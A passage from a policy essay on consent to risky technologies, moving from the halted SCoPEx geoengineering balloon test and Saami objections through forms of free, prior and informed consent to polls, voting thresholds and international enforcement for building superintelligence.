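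The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon, had said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that it would fly only if the flight was legal and "ethically appropriate". On 31 March it called the flight off under pressure from Indigenous people and environmental groups (Goering, 2021). Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending any flight in Sweden until the public there had discussed it, and the Keutsch Group agreed that the discussion should include Indigenous people.

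That discussion never took place. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by Shaw and Stock, reports that the team suspended its work in August 2023. In March 2024 Frank Keutsch, who led the project, announced that he was no longer pursuing it and said it was time to focus on other research. The Saami objection clearly helped to stop the Swedish flight, but its role in the end of the project three years later is less clear.

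### The size of a test and the size of what it leads to

The Kiruna flight's place on the sliding scale depends on whether we rate the experiment or the technology it prepares for. As an experiment, the flight belongs well below the dirt road, and at most the team should have consulted the Saami. But if we rate the technology, the flight belongs above the dam, because a mistake with the world's climate could harm billions of people.

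There is a good practical reason to look ahead to the technology. *Dimming the midnight sun?* observes that Indigenous peoples have often been able to stop a project only at the start, before others have spent money on it and can cite that spending as a reason to continue. The first test well in an oil field raises the same problem.

The research team's case for SCoPEx also depended on the technology, because the experiment was meant to improve estimates of the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering. If the technology's importance counts in favour of a test, its dangers should count as well.

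But a rule that always judges a test by what it might lead to would cover far too much. Computer models of the climate and laboratory measurements of how chalk dust reacts with ozone also bring solar geoengineering closer. If all such research needed the consent of everyone the finished technology might affect, nobody could study it. The SCoPEx team made a similar argument in a passage that the Saami Council quoted, saying that no single project should have to settle whether deployment would be ethical or who should decide on it. Research in other fields has not had to meet that burden.

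The Council answered that solar geoengineering has exceptional risks, so it can't be treated like other research. Exceptional risks justify special care, but not necessarily a requirement to get consent for a balloon flight that releases nothing. Governments could instead allow the experiment and prohibit deployment. Climate Central reports that two supporters of the research, David Keith and Edward Parson, proposed something similar in an essay, with governments coordinating small experiments and blocking some activities, at least for now.

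The Convention on Biological Diversity's decision on geoengineering, which the Keutsch Group quotes, makes an exception for "small scale scientific research studies" in a controlled setting, if scientists have assessed the effects beforehand. The convention's decision on gene drives, Decision 14/19, makes no such exception, and its conditions expressly cover experimental releases.

The difference makes sense because researchers can keep a geoengineering test small, but they may not be able to keep a gene drive test small once it begins. Two kilograms of chalk dust will fall out of the sky whatever anyone hopes to do later. A few mosquitoes with a gene drive may breed, and if the drive works as intended, the experiment could become the deployment.

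Experiments towards superintelligence could be of either kind. Training a weak system to study how it behaves is more like the balloon, while a training run that might produce a system nobody can control is more like releasing a gene drive. If developers can tell beforehand which kind they are running, the risk from a run of the second kind is reason enough to seek consent, and they don't have to predict where the research will lead.

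### Tests as a source of information

Supporters of small tests reply that people can give *informed* consent only if someone has found out what a technology would do, which may require experiments. Keith and Parson wrote, "Informed policy judgments require research." The Keutsch Group added that the limits of existing computer models might make solar geoengineering look better than it is. Its experiment could therefore have given opponents better evidence.

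Long, Loy and Morgan (2015), in *Start research on climate engineering*, also claimed that small, safe experiments build trust and let people try out ways of governing the research. The opposite happened in Kiruna, but the researchers had picked a site before speaking to the people who lived there. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes a better example from Australia, where scientists who wanted to brighten clouds near the Great Barrier Reef first sought the consent of the local Manduburra organisation. The experiment went ahead, and an observer took part.

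The argument from information is sound but incomplete. Requiring the world's informed consent before anyone may gather the information would be circular. The solution is to separate consent to a test from consent to the technology, as Tauli-Corpuz separated consent to exploration from consent to mining. But this protects people only if they can still refuse the technology after the test. Nobody has a right to refuse what others do in the stratosphere, so the Saami Council had some reason to fear that it would have no chance to object after the test.

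A small test also provides limited information. SCoPEx might have shown how chalk dust affects ozone, but a plume one kilometre long could not have shown what cooling the planet would do to the monsoon, let alone whether governments would keep the system running for centuries without a war. People asked to accept the technology would need to know these things as well, and some may be impossible to learn without trying it on a large scale.

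Another reply is that if careful scientists stop their research, less careful people may do it instead. Temple reported in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* that Gernot Wagner, who once directed Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, warned of "irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". The worry is serious but also convenient, since anybody who wants to run a risky experiment can claim that someone worse would run it instead.

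The dispute may already have made researchers more secretive. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, writes that one of the project's leaders concluded that "we won't be open in the same way" next time. She also describes a test in Alameda, California, in which researchers sprayed salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier until elected officials voted to stop it. She thinks the lack of an open process contributed to that decision. Critics can only object to tests they hear about, so without a rule that binds everyone, the scientists who announce their plans are the most likely to have them stopped.

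Bedsworth wants governance to begin when the research does. Harvard set up her committee in 2019, years after the scientists had begun to plan SCoPEx, and outsiders accused it of existing to justify the project. Jinnah, Talati and other committee members argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that standard rules made in advance could reduce such tensions. Other proposals do not centre on consent. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (2025) would judge experiments by their scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency, so an experiment could do well on all four even if the people living below it had refused.

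### Who was asked, and who could stop the work

Neither Target Malaria nor the SCoPEx team sought consent from everyone the technology might one day affect. Target Malaria asked villages. In Sweden, the SCoPEx team had asked none of the people living nearby when the dispute began, and the remedy its advisory committee later proposed covered only local people. The committee told Harvard to involve the communities near the launch site before any future flight, in a closing statement forwarded by Lockley (2024) in *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*.

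Only the Saami Council and its allies called for agreement on the same scale as the technology, and "full, global consensus" is a far stricter standard than FPIC. In their letter, they did not explain how the world would reach it, or whether a single country that disagreed could prevent it. Aaron Cooper, a legal researcher, asked how to interpret FPIC for matters of global concern. In *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment*, he thought that a duty only to share information would be too weak, and that handing over part of the decision might work better. He did not say who besides Indigenous peoples should receive a part.

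The Saami had no recognised power to veto the flight. They stopped it by persuading or embarrassing the organisations that could call it off, and a less prominent people might have failed. The Council then gathered support for a letter to Harvard, and more than thirty Indigenous organisations signed it. The Council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, said the signatories did not approve of solar geoengineering above their own lands or "in any ecosystem anywhere".

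A people's authority over its territory can support a right to refuse the research there, but not a right to stop it everywhere. Suppose people on a low-lying island wanted the research because rising seas were about to flood their homes. If a Saami refusal stopped it everywhere, the Saami would be deciding the islanders' future. But the islanders could also decide the Saami's future by launching particles that drifted over Sweden, so a rule that lets each people refuse on its own territory cannot settle the dispute.

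In practice, one refusal usually stops a single test while work on the technology continues. Harvard's other research on solar geoengineering continued after SCoPEx ended, and Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that small outdoor experiments are becoming more common, despite strong opposition to publicly visible ones.

Researchers can also look for another host country. The SCoPEx team had planned to fly in the United States before it turned to Sweden. The Saami Council believes Indigenous opposition in the United States drove the project away, while the Keutsch Group blames the pandemic and a contractor that could not obtain launch services. Either way, the Saami could not have known that refusing the flight would end the project, since another country might have accepted it.

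The weakness of local consent is clearest in an experiment off Haida Gwaii, the Canadian islands where the Haida live. An entrepreneur wanted to put iron in the sea to make plankton grow, and promised the Haida income from carbon credits. *Dimming the midnight sun?* reports that one of the two Haida band councils approved the experiment, while the other did not and many Haida rejected it. The entrepreneur went ahead with one council's approval, even though the ocean doesn't belong to any one people.

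## What the strongest form of consent would require

When the Saami Council asked for "full, global consensus" on solar geoengineering, it was making two separate demands. A refusal had to be enough to stop the research, and almost everyone had to agree before it could resume. A village with only a right to be consulted can vote unanimously against a road and still watch the government build it. A people with the right to refuse can stop a dam by a narrow vote, if its customs let a majority decide.

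### Six forms of agreement

Forms of agreement differ in strength according to what happens when people say no. Suppose a ministry wants to move a village to make room for a reservoir, and the villagers refuse.

| Form of agreement | Who holds the power | What happens after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The ministry | The villagers know when to pack |
| Public consultation | The ministry, once it has heard comments | The ministry considers the villagers' letters and may build |
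| Consultation aimed at consent | The ministry, after an honest attempt to agree | The ministry must look for terms the villagers could accept, but may build if the talks fail |
| Presumption against proceeding | The villagers, unless the ministry proves its case to an impartial body | The ministry may not build unless it shows, for example, that the city has no other source of water |
| Requirement of consent | The villagers | The ministry may not build |
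| Prohibition that consent cannot lift | Whoever enforces the limit, usually a court | The ministry may not build, and could not have built if the villagers had said yes |

Public consultation here means that officials collect comments on a plan. States owe Indigenous peoples a stronger form of consultation, which must aim to obtain their consent.

The largest step is from consultation aimed at consent to a presumption against proceeding without it. When only consultation is required, the ministry can build even if the talks fail, so the villagers have to persuade it not to. Under a presumption, failed talks stop the project unless the ministry can persuade a judge to allow it.

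### Whether the scale ends at consent

The argument's fourth premise, that an impact beyond the top of the scale requires at least what the top requires, assumes that the top requires consent. But the *Saramaka* judgment also contains the survival limit, which forbids a state from ending a people's existence as a people, and the judges left open whether the people could waive it. If the people cannot, a vote on the gravest projects would be pointless, because no result would make them lawful. The premise would still be true in a narrow sense, since a prohibition is stricter than consent. But the conclusion that nobody may build superintelligence without the strongest consent would be misleading, because it suggests that somebody may build it with that consent.

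There are good reasons to think that consent can't justify some projects. A woman may sail round the world alone at great risk to herself, but the people on her street can't vote to send their neighbours' children with her. Nor can a majority of the world's people give away the lives of the rest. The objection that such limits are paternalistic, because adults should be free to take risks, works only when the people who accept a risk are the only ones who bear it. For superintelligence, that would be true only if everybody accepted the risk.

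So the fourth premise holds only for risks that people could reasonably accept in return for the benefits. Above that level of risk, the scale requires prohibition instead of consent, but nobody has established where that level is.

Like the survival limit, the scientific condition in the Statement on Superintelligence applies regardless of public support. The statement requires both scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in, so the prohibition would remain if 90 per cent of the public wanted superintelligence but most scientists still thought it unsafe.

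The survival limit, however, concerns what a project would do to a people, which a court can rule on. The Statement's condition depends on what scientists believe, and the text does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Its prohibition could also end one day, whereas the survival limit does not expire.

Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority over what is acceptable. If they agreed that the chance of extinction was one in a thousand, other people could judge as well as they could whether the benefits justified it. This is a reason to keep both conditions, and to ask the scientists first, because the public needs their estimate to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

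The policy analyst Dean Ball raised another objection to the scientific condition in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying he did not understand how existing research could proceed if superintelligence had to wait until someone proved it safe. He would have kept silent about a statement that simply said "never". The Statement needs an answer to this objection, since scientists can hardly agree that a system is safe before anybody has studied something like it.

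### Three AI projects on the scale

No law applies this scale to AI. By analogy, a company's program for translating Portuguese business letters would belong near the bottom. Some translators would lose work and the program would make mistakes, but the company could withdraw it the next day. Notice to users would normally be enough, with a public consultation if a government planned to use the program in courts or hospitals. Size could be a poor guide here too. If the company had used a people's secret rites as training data, that people would have a strong claim to refuse, however modest the product.

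A general-purpose model at today's frontier is harder to place. It affects many more people, in many kinds of work, and a developer that publishes such a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. But the effect on most individuals is milder than losing a home or a river. This suggests requiring consultation aimed at consent, and the independent assessment that *Saramaka* requires before any project.

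Scher and colleagues would be much stricter. Their limit on computation would prohibit new training on the scale of OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120B, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could do enormous harm. They also worry that frontier models are a step toward superintelligence, because an AI system that can do AI research could speed up its development.

A reasonable compromise would be to start with consultation. Once independent testers find that a model can do most of the work of building its successor, the project would have to stop unless the company could show why it should continue.

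A system meant to outperform everyone would need at least consent, and it would be prohibited for as long as the chance of losing control was higher than people could reasonably accept. Companies could deny that they were building such a system and claim that they were only training their next general-purpose model. Mowshowitz points out that the Statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a reasonable prohibition would hardly affect development in that time. The critics can answer that officials might mistake ordinary models for dangerous ones and block them.

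### What the polls asked

Hardin cites a poll that the Future of Life Institute released when it launched the Statement. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development.

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave examples and mentioned the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear.

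The 64 per cent combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34 per cent would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) So about half of the 64 per cent would allow superhuman AI on that condition.

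The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 5 per cent of respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". In the launch release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the survey firm, Bryson Gillette, also offered the answer that companies should develop the technology through normal business processes, and people who chose it are probably content with the status quo. They and the 5 per cent together made up 16 per cent of respondents. Another 16 per cent gave answers that the firm classed as ambiguous. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by four to one.

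In the same survey, 64 per cent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. A year later, in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll covered 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The question was about the pace of AI in general, so the matching figure does not confirm the earlier result on superintelligence.

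Wording matters even more when people are asked about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which only 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The two findings are compatible, since a person may worry about a danger she thinks unlikely.

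The answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* gives the results. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. A campaigner could therefore quote the survey as support for a ban while a company quoted it as opposition to one.

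CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. These polls show that most Americans want more caution. They don't show how many would still refuse superintelligence if strict safety rules were the alternative, or what the other 96 per cent of humanity thinks.

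It is also unclear whether Americans want to make the decision themselves. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

### Why a poll is not consent

Respondents to these polls had no power to refuse, and they were judging a kind of technology rather than a particular developer, date or safety plan. A random sample resembles the public statistically, but nobody has authorised its members to decide for everyone else, in the way a people authorises its institutions.

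A company that found 80 per cent support in next year's poll would still not have the public's consent, especially if it had paid to create that support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembers hearing at the company that "we need to sell the public on AGI". Advertising would not meet the FPIC requirement for full and objective information.

It is harder to explain what that information would be. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with any certainty why an AI system made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. If consent requires knowing a project's likely effects, and even the developers cannot predict them, then nobody can consent to superintelligence.

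The standard in medicine is less demanding. A patient can consent to an experimental operation with an uncertain outcome if she knows its purpose, the main dangers, how unsure the doctors are and what will probably happen if she declines. Consenting to superintelligence would also mean consenting to a gamble, which people can do if they know it is one. They would need to know the range of expert estimates, why the experts disagree, who would profit and that a failure might be permanent.

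Most people are not yet in that position. In the institute's survey, just under half of respondents correctly judged whether AI systems can already deceive people. Bryson Gillette also found that 79 per cent of the best-informed group saw possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the least informed. Better information might therefore increase opposition, though the two groups also differ in education and income.

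Testing could give people a better estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then examine it. But the tests in his model usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 20 per cent chance, and are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones. The public would be best informed when the system was already running in a laboratory, and would still not know which odds it was accepting.

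### How many people have to agree

Asking a group for consent requires a decision rule that turns many individual answers into one. The Inter-American Court let the Saramaka decide by their own customs and did not require all of the roughly 30,000 of them to agree. Their consent is strong because their refusal stops the project, whichever decision rule they use.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study such rules mathematically. In the simplest one, an option has society's consent if the share of voters who approve it reaches a fixed *approval threshold*. With *n* voters and a threshold of α, it needs at least α*n* approvals. The smallest group that can stop it by withholding approval is the *blocking minority*, although at low thresholds it is actually a majority. For 100 voters:

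| Approval threshold | Approvals needed | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 | 51 |
| 75 per cent | 75 | 26 |
| 100 per cent | 100 | 1 |

Dong and colleagues think some decisions might demand 90 per cent approval and 40 per cent might be enough for others, but the model does not determine the threshold. They tested their rules on AI-generated answers to ethical questions, priorities for kidney transplants, political elections, dilemmas for self-driving cars and simulated votes. They did not write about superintelligence.

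The threshold would matter a great deal for superintelligence. Suppose 100 voters were divided like the respondents in the institute's survey. Only 16 would approve of superhuman AI now, so it would fail at all three thresholds. If scientists then confirmed that it was safe, the 34 who had asked for confirmation might join them, bringing the total to 50, which just meets the lowest threshold. It would still fail at 75 per cent, even if everyone with an ambiguous answer also approved, because the 30 who said "never" could block it. So even after a scientific consensus, "strong public buy-in" might be achievable or nearly impossible, depending on the threshold, which the Statement doesn't specify.

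A threshold also ignores how much the opponents would lose. Dong and colleagues object that it treats scattered, mild dislike the same as a minority's shared, serious objection. Under their standard of proportional protection, a group can block the options it likes least, in proportion to its size, as long as none of its members approves of them. In 50 of their 319 cases with AI-generated answers, a simple majority accepted at least one answer that a united minority should have been able to block under this standard.

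This makes the wording of the ballot important. Suppose it has four options: build superintelligence now, build it after a treaty, ban it for ten years, or ban it for good. Under the proportional rule, 26 of 100 voters can block building it now if they all disapprove of that option and rank it last. If the only options are building and not building, blocking it takes 51 voters. The variant that Dong and colleagues favour compares the number of people who object with the number who approve. With two options, 34 objectors can stop a proposal that the other 66 voters approve, so the variant in effect requires a two-thirds majority.

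A right to refuse doesn't require unanimity, though critics of consent often assume that its strongest form must. Under a unanimity rule, any one of eight billion people could stop the project, and might do so for a silly reason or offer to sell their approval. If the threshold were 99 per cent, blocking the project would take more than 80 million people.

The critics have a point about why the right exists. A people holds the right to FPIC as a group, so it can decide by majority. But the best reason for extending consent to everyone was each person's right not to be put at risk, and a woman who voted no has not agreed to the risk, even if her neighbours voted yes. Taken strictly, that right again requires unanimity. On Hansson's weaker version, a large majority in favour would be evidence that the arrangement is fair to her, but it would not replace her own consent.

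Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk whether or not she consented, so they hold that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. They do not propose to let her refuse, and a share of the benefits is worth nothing to her if the project kills her. In *Saramaka*, the Court required a similar sharing of benefits, but in addition to consent.

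### What refusal would cost

People who refuse superintelligence may leave patients without a cure, just as people who refuse a dam may leave a city without electricity. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and believes superintelligence could greatly reduce them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to risk surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

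In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

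This model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

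About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. That would be difficult if the risk were 1 per cent, but perhaps quite easy if it were 20 per cent. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death is generous, because new treatments take time to test and to reach people.

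These calculations cover only people who are already alive. In a forum version of the paper, Bostrom warns that other important factors, including future generations, would affect the best timing overall. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk to those generations. Bostrom's reasoning gives older people more reason than younger ones to want an early launch. Häggström is 58, yet in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and people may care about more than their own remaining years.

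The comparison with surgery also supports consent. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. Launching superintelligence would be like performing a single operation on eight billion patients with different interests. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. No decision rule can satisfy both a dying woman, who may lose her only chance of a cure without a launch, and her healthy neighbour, who may lose 50 years of life to a risk he would have declined.

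There are two reasons to let the refusal stand. Humanity could change its mind after waiting five years, though too late for the people who died in the meantime, whereas extinction would be permanent for everyone. Refusing superintelligence would also leave other medical research in place, including research that uses narrower AI tools, so patients would lose only what superintelligence alone could provide, though that might still be a great deal. People who demand a right to refuse should admit this potential loss, as Scher and colleagues do.

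### When another country goes ahead

A people that refuses a mine keeps its hill, but Americans who refused superintelligence would still face the same danger if China built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

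Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the two countries lead a worldwide coalition, which a council of the two would govern at first. No one could keep more than about $500,000 worth of advanced AI chips outside a monitored facility, and countries that refused to join could face sanctions. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet.

Mowshowitz says that Ball and another critic, Sriram Krishnan, fear that stopping everyone would take a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which they consider worse than the danger. Mowshowitz denies that these are the only two choices, and someone else in the exchange replied that states already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. The critics are right that enforcement would be intrusive. Inspectors would have to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for, and the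 ban would apply even to a government that wanted superintelligence for its own people.

Under a rule of consent, a treaty could prohibit superintelligence without asking every country first, because a right to refuse a project does not include a right to have it, as the dispute in Burkina Faso showed. Lifting the prohibition, however, would need the consent of the people at risk, and a council of two governments could not give that consent for everyone else.

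Americans disagree about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May and found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

In late 2026, AI companies decide whether to attempt superintelligence, and the American government has mostly let them. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. After meeting several technology leaders at the White House in September, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH.

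On the scale of agreement, most of the world gets notice at best. Americans can also vote, and AI has become an issue in the November 2026 midterms. But in the poll that Labow reports, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects AI to take his job, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."
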